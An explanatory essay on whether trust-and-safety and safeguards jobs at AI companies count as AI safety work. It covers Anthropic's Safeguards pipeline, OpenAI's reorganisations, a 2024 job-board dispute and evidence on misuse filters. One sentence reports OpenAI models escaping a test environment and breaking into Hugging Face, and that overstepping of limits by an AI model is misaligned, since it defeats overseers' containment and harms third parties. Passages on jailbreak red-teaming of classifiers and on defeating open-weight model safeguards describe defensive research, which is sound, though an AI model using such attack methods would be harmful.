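# Do trust-and-safety and safeguards jobs count as AI safety careers?

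## What do trust-and-safety and safeguards staff at AI companies do?

Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules on what people may do with an online service, and find and stop abuse. The field developed at social networks and online marketplaces. Companies that sell access to AI models now hire for much the same work and often call it safeguards, which covers the filters, monitoring, policies and enforcement used to stop people from using a model for harm. Among people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, some count these jobs as AI safety work or at least a step towards it, while others see them as a distraction or a way to make the company look responsible.

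Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that left no survivors would be a clear example. Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for bad ends, such as having a chatbot write the messages for a romance scam. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from the closed system in which the company was testing them, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). There was no account to ban, because no malicious customer was behind the attack.

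Misuse and misalignment don't have to be existential risks, and companies set their thresholds for severe harm well below that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. The risks it lists include misuse, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI names misalignment as one possible cause of loss of control.

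### From platforms to AI companies

Most people in trust and safety write policy, investigate, test new products for flaws or support victims rather than moderate content, according to *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), an article in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety. The study is based on interviews with 47 current and former staff between June 2023 and July 2024. Most had been managers or directors at some point, and almost three quarters had worked in the field for ten or more years. Those who entered the field early had mostly done so by accident, from backgrounds as different as social work and computer science.

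The interviews also show how the work changed as platforms grew. In young companies a few people did everything, until volume forced them to specialise. One interviewee recalled that when staff took down the Islamic State group's execution videos around 2014 and 2015, people uploaded them again, and even a thousand reviewers could not have kept up. The team asked the engineers for a tool that would find every matching copy. Other companies outsourced review, opened regional offices for local languages, and rewrote their rules so that a large workforce or a program could apply them consistently. An AI company's safeguards team needs such rules from the start, because a rule that only an experienced person can interpret is of little use across millions of conversations.

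Shulruff and Menking think trust and safety arguably falls short of being a profession, because the work requires no formal education, training or licence. They add that the boundary has blurred as the field has gained university courses, shared glossaries and a professional association. An international standard adopted the name "trust and safety" in 2025. Trust-and-safety workers are hard to count because they need no licence and their job titles vary from firm to firm. TrustCon, the field's main conference, drew more than 1,350 people from nearly 450 companies and 34 countries in 2026, though this indicates how widespread the work is more than how many people do it.

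The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which resembles a trade body, runs that conference. It admits practitioners, aspiring practitioners, and researchers or non-profit staff whose work touches the field, and offers them a curriculum, a job board and a library of publications. The Integrity Institute, a separate non-profit that former Facebook staff founded in 2021, is more like a think tank. It draws on people who have done the same work under the name "integrity" and shares their experience with policymakers and the public.

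Studies differ on whom trust-and-safety staff serve. Protecting users was by far the most common motive among Shulruff and Menking's interviewees. Denyer Willis had earlier concluded, from 64 interviews and observation of a cross-company group, that staff mainly protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking recruited through events and personal referrals and asked people about their own motives, so their study is better evidence of how staff understand the job than of whose interests prevail when users' and companies' interests conflict. Some of their interviewees complained that colleagues treated them as a cost, or as the people who block launches.

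### One scam, followed through Anthropic's Safeguards team

At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a team called Safeguards handles misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) sets out the stages of that work, which a romance scam can illustrate. Suppose someone wants Claude to write hundreds of affectionate messages to strangers, and later to ask those strangers for money.

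The first defence is a written rule, the Usage Policy, which Safeguards drafts to set out what people may do with Claude. A specialist is responsible for the policy on fraud and scams. According to Anthropic's job advertisement *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams*, that person works out how phishing, impersonation and other schemes operate, then writes policy language that both a model and a human reviewer can apply. When setting policy, the team considers how likely and how widespread a misuse is, and looks at physical, psychological, economic and societal harm as well as harm to personal autonomy. On some subjects, it also brings in outside experts and tries difficult prompts on the model to see where the policy fails.

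Safeguards staff next work with the fine-tuning teams, who adjust a model's behaviour after its first broad training, to discuss what Claude should and should not do. Claude learns, for example, to recognise and decline attempts to create fraudulent content. If it keeps failing on some kind of request, the teams can change the reward model, which scores answers during training, or the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives along with the user's messages.

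Before launch, the team tests whether the model behaves as it was trained to. It gives the model requests that clearly violate the rules, then ambiguous requests and long conversations that gradually become suspicious. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. These tests can change a product. When Anthropic was preparing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before release, the team built new detection methods and a way to turn the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

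Once the model is public, classifiers do the initial detection of misuse. These are models, in Anthropic's case versions of Claude, that monitor traffic for particular violations as they happen. If a classifier detects a likely attempt at spam, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Staff can also warn the account holder or close the account.

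Much of the skill lies in deciding how readily a classifier should flag a conversation. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the classifier flags. If there are 200 scam conversations in an hour and a classifier flags 100 conversations, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Lowering the threshold would catch more scammers but also flag more innocent users, such as novelists writing love letters. Anthropic's fraud analyst sets this trade-off with data scientists. It matters a good deal at the company's scale, where classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) without a large computing bill or much wrongful enforcement.

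A careful scammer will spread the work over many accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. Threat investigators therefore look for patterns by comparing an account's activity with typical use, checking outside reports against internal data, and watching the forums and messaging platforms where offenders talk. For some risks, such as hacking, Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal a campaign that isn't visible in any single exchange. Engineers pass what they learn to research teams, who use it to make later models more resistant to misuse.

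The same team handles other harms differently. To find child sexual abuse images, Anthropic compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with databases of known material. A flat refusal may be the wrong answer to someone talking about self-harm, so the team took advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it works with government bodies and private firms to test how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Staff who deal with romance scams therefore share a team and many of their tools with staff who deal with weapons of mass destruction, which is a large part of why it is hard to say whether this work is AI safety. All of this is Anthropic's own account of its methods, and the company did not publish with it any measure of how much abuse gets through.

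### The jobs

The fraud policy analyst has an operational job that involves a good deal of writing. The analyst reviews flagged cases, drafts the guidelines that classifiers use, and explains the rules to legal and sales colleagues.

Enforcement analysts build the processes for enforcing a company's rules. Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* works on trafficking, sextortion and harassment. The analyst tunes detection, keeps sets of reference cases for testing it, and decides where permitted adult content ends and exploitation begins. The analyst also investigates, searching large datasets for offenders' behaviour, writing intelligence reports, and maintaining contacts with hotlines and charities so that a case can reach someone able to act offline. Anthropic warns applicants about disturbing material and on-call duty, both familiar parts of trust-and-safety work at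 older platforms.

A safety-evaluation analyst focuses more on the model than on any particular offender. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* role, the analyst is expected to run tests before and after a launch, tell colleagues when a new version behaves worse than the last, and make sure someone fixes the problem. The analyst also has to replace tests that every model passes, since the company learns nothing from their results.

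Engineers build the tools that analysts use. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* works on monitoring systems, abuse detection and the internal dashboards where analysts review suspicious activity, while its *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* trains the detection models. Anthropic lists both jobs under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". The software job also includes catching "unwanted model behaviors", so at least some of the monitoring covers the model as well as its users. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* makes tools for labelling data and studying failures, with a focus on mental health and vulnerable users.

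Programme managers make sure someone is responsible for every known problem before a launch goes ahead. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* tracks risks, mitigations and open decisions from early planning until after release, and runs the incident-response process.

Responsible-AI posts focus instead on the fairness, privacy, transparency and legal compliance of a company's AI products. They therefore deal with harm that a product can do even when customers use it as intended, such as a hiring tool that marks down women. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Trustworthy AI team. In late 2025 the company advertised for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Trustworthy AI* to study how models affect society, give the public a say in the values that models express, and arrange outside checks. The same team has since sought a *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* to explain safety work to the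 public, a post that OpenAI lists under Marketing. Some safeguards staff also do this kind of work. Anthropic's Safeguards team tests whether Claude's answers on jobs or healthcare change with a person's race or gender.

### OpenAI's Safety Systems, alignment and preparedness

OpenAI stopped looking for a new head of its trust-and-safety division after Dave Willner stepped down in July 2023, and replaced the division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), a repost of a news item. Safety Systems was to work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing dangers in new models.

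By late 2026 Safety Systems had become much broader than its predecessor. OpenAI describes its scope as evaluations, safeguards, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and decisions about release. It includes a policy-writing group, which OpenAI's *Model Policy* presents alongside the engineering and Trustworthy AI teams, and people who work on misalignment. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is a post for training AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to avoid unintended harmful actions. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is a post for demonstrating how future systems could go wrong. OpenAI names Integrity and User Operations as teams that Safety Systems works with, so some of the work that Anthropic puts inside Safeguards may be done outside Safety Systems.

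A separate department does alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A researcher in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* role works on methods that keep a model faithful to human intent, even in adversarial or high-stakes settings. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* role is in a group that studies how to train models to follow instructions, check their work and report their limits honestly. The group publishes some of its results.

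Preparedness staff assess how dangerous a model's abilities are and what safeguards they require. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Models that reach a "Critical" threshold also require safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

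These divisions changed repeatedly during 2026. In February OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a successor to Superalignment. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that Glaese is also head of alignment. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. OpenAI's research chief argued that the change would give safety staff an earlier voice in decisions about models. Critics replied that a team inside research has less power to delay a product. The head of ethics and the former head of Mission Alignment had also left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

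Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to TNW and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate subjects.

The same executives at OpenAI thus oversee work on both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also puts protection against both under a single heading on external deployment. Depending on the role, someone who joins Safety Systems might spend the year on chatbot replies to distressed users or on agents that evade their controls.

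## Who counts these jobs as AI safety work, and by what test?

People who run job boards for those worried about AI have to answer this question when they decide which jobs to list. The fullest public argument about which jobs belong took place in July 2024, over the board run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. In the dispute, people had to say what they meant by a safety job, but they were arguing about jobs at OpenAI, mostly in research, so it bears only indirectly on fraud analysts and policy writers.

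### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's listings

80,000 Hours had earlier taken a broad view of what belonged on its job board. As late as February 2024, a staff member defended listing even non-safety roles at AI companies, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers. That spring, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, and the company dissolved its Superalignment team. The public also learned that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

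In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July 2024, Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, called on 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs because of the company's conduct. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team and, Arnold wrote, provided nowhere near that much. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the board false information about safety processes. Several former employees no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful.

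Arnold accepted that some people might do good work there, but they would need to keep their own view of the risk and tell useful research from research that mainly improved the product. A job board can't select for those skills. Arnold was less sure about delisting computer-security posts. Arnold also thought 80,000 Hours should not advertise Anthropic jobs, though the case against them was less clear.

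Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied in less than two hours. Barnes had also lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities, but did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. The board was meant to point people to jobs where they could work on a major problem or build career capital, the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that help in later jobs. After the spring's news, Barnes had dropped OpenAI roles with a looser connection to safety and kept only information security and direct safety work. The security jobs were easy to defend, since it is better to prevent others from obtaining even a reckless company's models. Barnes thought the safety jobs were worth filling too, even if the people in them had little power inside the company.

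Arnold then asked for a test that would catch safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety work when it does little to reduce the risk in question. Arnold argued that if 80,000 Hours trusted its listings, there had to be some possible OpenAI role "so clearly fake that you notice and stop listing it". Arnold's example was a live advertisement for an alignment researcher, whose duties included writing code to train models, running experiments, and building tools to manage data from human workers. Someone could do all of that while mainly making models more capable. Arnold estimated a 60% chance that the role was closer to capabilities work, with token mentions of alignment, and asked how Barnes would know if it were.

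### Judging by team

Barnes answered that the board was moving towards judging OpenAI's jobs by team. The Alignment Science team qualified because OpenAI described its purpose as finding ways to keep AI systems faithful to human intent when people can no longer supervise them directly. The Preparedness team qualified because its task was to track and prepare for catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

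Jobs on the Safety Systems team were harder to classify. Barnes definitely wanted people working on some of the problems in the team's description, such as detecting unknown kinds of harm and finding new ways that models fail, but safety work there was more likely to blend into product work. Whether to list a job therefore depended on what it addressed, and Barnes acknowledged that the board might need to be stricter. Safety Systems had partly replaced OpenAI's trust-and-safety division, so this is the closest Barnes came to saying whether trust-and-safety jobs count as AI safety work.

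Barnes also named two things that would count against listing a team's roles:

- The team publishes no relevant safety research within something like a year.
- OpenAI rewrites the team's stated goal so that it has less of a safety focus.

Both conditions are easier for a research group to meet than for a safeguards team. Investigators who catch scammers may do excellent work and publish little of it, partly because describing their methods in detail would help the scammers. A change in the stated goal is easier to check, but the goal is still the company's description of itself.

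That was Arnold's main objection. A company can lie about a role or describe it vaguely, or its staff can sincerely but wrongly believe that work on current models will teach them how to control much more powerful ones. An outsider reading the advertisement would find it very hard to tell these cases apart. Barnes agreed that the disagreement was partly about trust, and did not expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Arnold's distrust was reasonable given the compute promise, but the descriptions could still be informative, since a company can make a false promise about resources and still describe a team's work accurately.

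OpenAI's reorganisations have since made it harder to judge jobs by team. It is unclear whether Preparedness still exists as a team, and a misalignment researcher and a policy writer in Safety Systems could share a manager but do almost entirely different work. Barnes's role-by-role assessment of Safety Systems remains the most useful part of the test.

### Purpose or net effect?

Arnold also posted *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. A commenter there called Elizabeth applied a much stricter test than Barnes had. She would call a role a genuine safety role only if any qualified person who took it would increase safety faster than capabilities. She put the chance that OpenAI had such a role at about zero.

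One commenter pointed to recent OpenAI papers that were clearly attempts to reduce catastrophic risk from misalignment, and added that most people who joined to do that kind of research had not been moved to product work against their will. Another commenter objected that a typical recruit might stay on safety research and still do harm, by improving OpenAI's models or by making the rest of the company look more respectable.

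Elizabeth later softened her position a little, writing that OpenAI might fund theoretical work that other people could use, though she did not expect the company to slow production much for the sake of safety. According to a further reply, a job researching and publishing techniques meant to reduce existential risk is an existential-safety job, whether or not OpenAI adopts them.

This disagreement is partly about OpenAI and partly about what the label means. Elizabeth wanted to judge a job by its net effect on the world, while her critics thought its purpose was enough. Net effect matters more to someone deciding whether to take the job, but hardly anyone can estimate it from outside, so it is not much use for sorting a list of jobs. Purpose is easier to check. It would include an engineer who trains a classifier to block questions about biological weapons, but not an analyst who works on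 romance scams, unless the analyst's methods also help against catastrophic misuse. Elizabeth's test would also require asking whether better safeguards speed up AI development by making the product easier to sell.

One participant in the thread wrote that on seeing OpenAI list a "safety" role, they were "like 55% confident that it has much to do with existential safety". They put "maybe 25%" on the role doing more good than harm for existential safety. A second participant asked whether this covered every job with "safety" in its name. They said OpenAI had many near-term safety roles, which were not deceptive at all because the descriptions explained the work perfectly clearly. The first participant replied that the figures were about roles like alignment researcher, and that they would have given an advertisement for a "superalignment role" more than 55%. The second still thought 55% was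 too low for a role that appeared to be about existential safety.

So the 55% and 25% are one person's guesses about alignment research posts at one company in 2024, not an estimate of how many trust-and-safety jobs reduce existential risk. If anything, the reply implies that trust-and-safety jobs aren't safetywashing in themselves, since anyone who applies to be Anthropic's fraud analyst can see that the job is about fraud. It would be safetywashing if the company or a careers adviser then counted the analyst as part of the company's effort to prevent human extinction.

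### Brand protection, user protection and survival

Other people worried about existential risk object that AI companies use "safety" both for stopping a chatbot from embarrassing them and for keeping humanity alive. A model may give much the same reason for refusing to write a sexual story as for refusing to explain how to make a plague. These critics think the trivial refusals make the serious ones look silly, and lead people who dislike what they call corporate censorship to dislike AI safety too. Some also accuse safety staff at OpenAI of having encouraged the confusion because protecting the brand won them influence inside the company.

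The two kinds of work can also overlap in practice. A commenter in the LessWrong thread had heard of people at OpenAI coming under heavy pressure to make their safety work help with products, and would not have been surprised if someone ended up on "better AI censorship" that made the company money and had no relevance to AI safety. Another participant would have been surprised, at least for the alignment post, because a different team did most of the content work and had little contact with the superalignment researchers. Both were passing on outside or second-hand impressions, but the first commenter's worry matches the one Barnes had about Safety Systems.

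The blurred vocabulary also has more innocent explanations. Researchers cannot test a future catastrophe directly, so they study a small model or a present-day failure and explain which larger danger they have in mind. Academics often do this, and their colleagues know how to interpret it. Trust-and-safety staff use "safety" in their own sense, which does not come from arguments about extinction. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees mostly wanted to protect users. By that standard, someone who keeps sextortion off a chatbot does safety work in the full sense, and the importance of that work does not depend on existential risk.

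One LessWrong participant asked the others to stop saying "genuine safety role" and describe the work instead, because people in the discussion disagreed about which research counts as AI safety. This would settle much of the argument about labels. An applicant learns more from "tunes classifiers that detect scams" than from "safety", and can then decide whether to make a career of working on scams.

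### What the job boards list now

The 2024 dispute changed the wording on the board more than the listings. Several people told Barnes that readers would take a listing as approval of the employer, whatever 80,000 Hours intended. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the board into jobs at employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a wider set of possibly useful jobs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drafted a much blunter notice that compared taking a job at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it causes. Even that draft made an exception for jobs in safety and computer security, which leaves open which jobs count as safety jobs.

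On 5 July Barnes announced new wording for the notices attached to these listings, but it was evidently easy to miss. Six days later the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #72* (2024) that the board still carried no warnings about OpenAI's record on safety or its treatment of staff. Another critic looked for the notice on 24 July and couldn't find it.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz called it very reasonable to join a lab to do safety work, as long as the applicant had judged the work to be legitimate and it would not effectively turn into capabilities work. Barnes was trying to apply similar conditions, but Mowshowitz expects the applicant to check them.

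80,000 Hours still sends readers to a list of jobs at frontier AI companies, the companies that build the most capable models. Barnes has since described the policy as posting no capabilities roles at these companies and aiming for jobs that can meaningfully contribute to safety, while admitting that mistakes happen. Barnes also ruled out listing a harmful job in the hope that a more conscientious person would do less damage in it. Some critics argue that if nobody can reliably control an AI much more intelligent than people, all safety work at a company trying to build one is safetywashing. That argument applies to alignment researchers as well as fraud analysts, so it doesn't help distinguish between their jobs.

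The fuller guide to what the organisation values is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It recommends four kinds of role:

- technical safety research and engineering, including alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and threat modelling
- some AI governance research and advocacy
- designing and carrying out company policies and processes for releasing systems safely
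- information security, such as protecting a model from theft

The same review advises readers to avoid jobs building more powerful models, and jobs in business, product, marketing, communications, sales and operations, unless they trust the company enough to want it to succeed. Trust and safety is in neither group. 80,000 Hours does mention misuse among the problems the recommended roles address, and it guesses in a note that some jobs less directly connected to catastrophe are often helpful too.

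Some safeguards jobs fit the recommended list fairly well. OpenAI's safety programme manager, for example, works on a process for safe release, and staff who test how much a model would help someone make a weapon do work close to threat modelling. The fraud analyst also writes company policy, but a rule about phishing is not much like the example 80,000 Hours gives for that category, a responsible scaling policy, which sets out what protections a company needs as its models become more dangerous. The omission may also be partly due to the review's age, since its last substantial update was in August 2024, a year before Anthropic published its account of how Safeguards works.

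A 2026 listing reflects a more generous view. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which is separate from the 80,000 Hours board, advertises an Anthropic job, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Violence and Extremism*, paying $285,000 to $330,000. The analyst reviews high-risk content, looks for new patterns of misuse, designs enforcement processes and helps engineers improve detection. This is recognisably trust-and-safety work, and most of the description would suit a job at a social network.

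The listing places the job under both "AI safety & policy" and "International security & cooperation". It tags the job with two routes to impact: direct high impact on an important cause, and building skills and career capital. So whoever chose the tags counted enforcement against violent extremists as AI safety work in its own right, as well as preparation for other work. But the listing gives no reasons, and the board is broad enough to include an Anthropic post for an economist alongside research jobs on biological threats and on AI systems that scheme against their developers.

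## Does preventing misuse lower the risk of catastrophe?

Anyone who counts misuse prevention as work against catastrophe has to believe four things:

1. People could cause a catastrophe with the help of AI.
2. Safeguards make that harder.
3. One more capable employee makes the safeguards better.
4. The work does not speed up dangerous AI development by more than it protects.

All four have to be true of a particular job, and they are true of only some safeguards jobs. The argument also leaves out misalignment.

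### Could someone cause a catastrophe with AI?

Biological weapons are the clearest candidate for catastrophic misuse. A pathogen spreads by itself, so a few people could do disproportionate damage, whereas a scammer has to find each victim. A model would add to this danger if it helped people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Of the 153 participants, 76 had only the internet and 77 had help from AI models. Most were undergraduates, and 84% scored in the bottom third of a scale of biology experience. Attendance was high, with 128 people at 35 or more of the 39 sessions. AI help made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of tasks.

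That is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, it did not test trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The higher threshold matters more to someone who cares only about existential risk, because a known agent could kill a great many people but is much less likely to end humanity.

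There is also a little evidence that people have tried to use AI models for bioweapons. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to do this with its models. A "possible" attempt could be anything from a serious plot to a student's badly worded question.

### What the filters stop

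Anthropic has published two studies of the classifiers that guard its models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In both, staff wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content, and models used it to generate training examples. Staff can therefore adapt the classifiers to a new threat by changing the list and retraining them.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers as it wrote them. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts written to extract forbidden answers, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protected model needed about 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real queries, which made it hard to deploy widely.

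*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the filter that needs much less computing. A probe, which is a very small detector that monitors the protected model's internal activity as it writes, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then used a weighted average of their two scores to determine whether to block the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. This includes justified refusals, so wrongful ones must have been rarer still. Most of the improvement on 0.38% did not come from the new design, since the team's updated version of the old one refused only 0.073%. The new design's clearer gain was in efficiency, as it used 3.5% of the old one's extra computing.

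Testers then spent about 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. In roughly 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight. The older design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, a rate nearly four times as high, though this comparison is very rough because the newer design's rate is based on a single discovery. Experts working outside the paid programme completely defeated an intermediate version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

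So the filters probably stop most casual attackers and slow down skilled ones. Stopping casual attackers is useful because novices have the most to gain from a model's help. But both studies measure only whether attackers can get answers past the filters, not whether anyone could build a weapon with those answers. If current models still help as little with laboratory work as the 2025 models did, blocking their answers prevents little harm. The filters prevent much more harm if Anthropic is right to treat its recent models as dangerous.

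### When other companies release the weights

A filter on Claude doesn't stop people from misusing another model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, which lets anyone run the models privately and remove their safeguards. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

Hacking is one example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also good at building complete attacks on software. In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude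 with its safeguards on. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits when a rival looks reckless. Blanco also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is not long, and investigators often can't tell which tools an attacker used.

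On this evidence, a company's filters delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about five months. The value of the delay depends on what other people do with it. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes longer, so the same delay may provide less protection against a pathogen.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on that outside work, calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, so they want institutions reformed. Resilience has one clear advantage over a company's filter, because a repaired server is harder to break into whichever model the attacker uses.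 If resilience is as neglected as they say, a capable person might do more good at a hospital network or a public-health agency than by joining a safeguards team. Filters would still help by giving those organisations time to prepare.

### What one more employee adds

A few people can make a large difference to a filter. Cunningham and colleagues credit three core contributors with developing the probe, and the system that used it needed about an eighth as much computing as their previous version. But those three were doing machine-learning research. A policy writer's effect is harder to measure, though classifiers trained on written rules will reproduce any gaps in those rules.

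It is harder to estimate what would have happened without the new employee. If Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the new employee adds only the difference between them. The company can also reassign its own staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in late 2026 it moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects including alignment. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the move as a shift into safeguards work. The arrival of so many experienced engineers could leave less for an outsider to add, or it could mean that the work was badly short of people. Either way, the transfers are better evidence of demand for engineers than of demand for fraud or extremism specialists.

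### Better filters and earlier release

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would not put new frontier models on general release until its misuse filters improved. He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. If Anthropic keeps to the release condition, its safeguards staff are doing more than public relations, because the company can't sell its newest models widely until their work is good enough.

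It also means that the faster they work, the sooner those models come out. A release had already waited for safeguards once that year. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Constantin reports Amodei saying that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. If an exceptional engineer had finished those safeguards in April, the company might have kept two months of its lead.

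Whether that would have been bad depends on how long Anthropic would be willing to wait. If it would hold a model back for as long as necessary, better filters mainly bring sales forward. But if competition would eventually push it to release the model with poor filters, better ones mainly protect the public. Anthropic imposed the hold on itself and could lift it. It also has new shareholders to satisfy. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it raised $81 billion in a stock-market flotation on 19 November. Investors did not object at first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on news of the pause.

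Critics worry about the effect on the whole industry, and Amodei concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence by trying to lead on both capability and safety. On that view, good filters help make the strategy commercially possible.

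One safeguards employee probably has little effect on that race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It doesn't cover the hold on releases. But Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model in its own capabilities research, so it can use the model internally while the public waits. Ending the hold a few weeks early would add revenue and competitive pressure, which are hard to measure, but would not give Anthropic's researchers a model they lacked. If an employee stops models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, that protection plausibly outweighs the effect on the race. This is harder to argue for an employee whose filters mostly make the product more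 acceptable to business customers.

### Karnofsky's ranking of the risks

Both sides can quote Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he listed 39 projects worth doing, including developing classifiers to block attempts to get round a model's safeguards. He also thinks a frontier company can reduce risk by developing safety measures so cheap that its competitors adopt them. The cost of Anthropic's filters later fell, as this plan requires.

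The same interview describes cyberattacks and persuasion as overrated AI risks, and AI-run AI research as the main concern. By that ranking, it matters a great deal which kind of misuse a safeguards engineer works to stop. The judgement about cyberattacks predates Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so it may need revising.

Karnofsky has a conflict of interest on whether people should work at Anthropic. His wife is a co-founder and the president of the company, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. He argues that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, because others would take the money and much of the talent. This conclusion favors Anthropic, his employer, but it could still be right.

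### Harm without a malicious user

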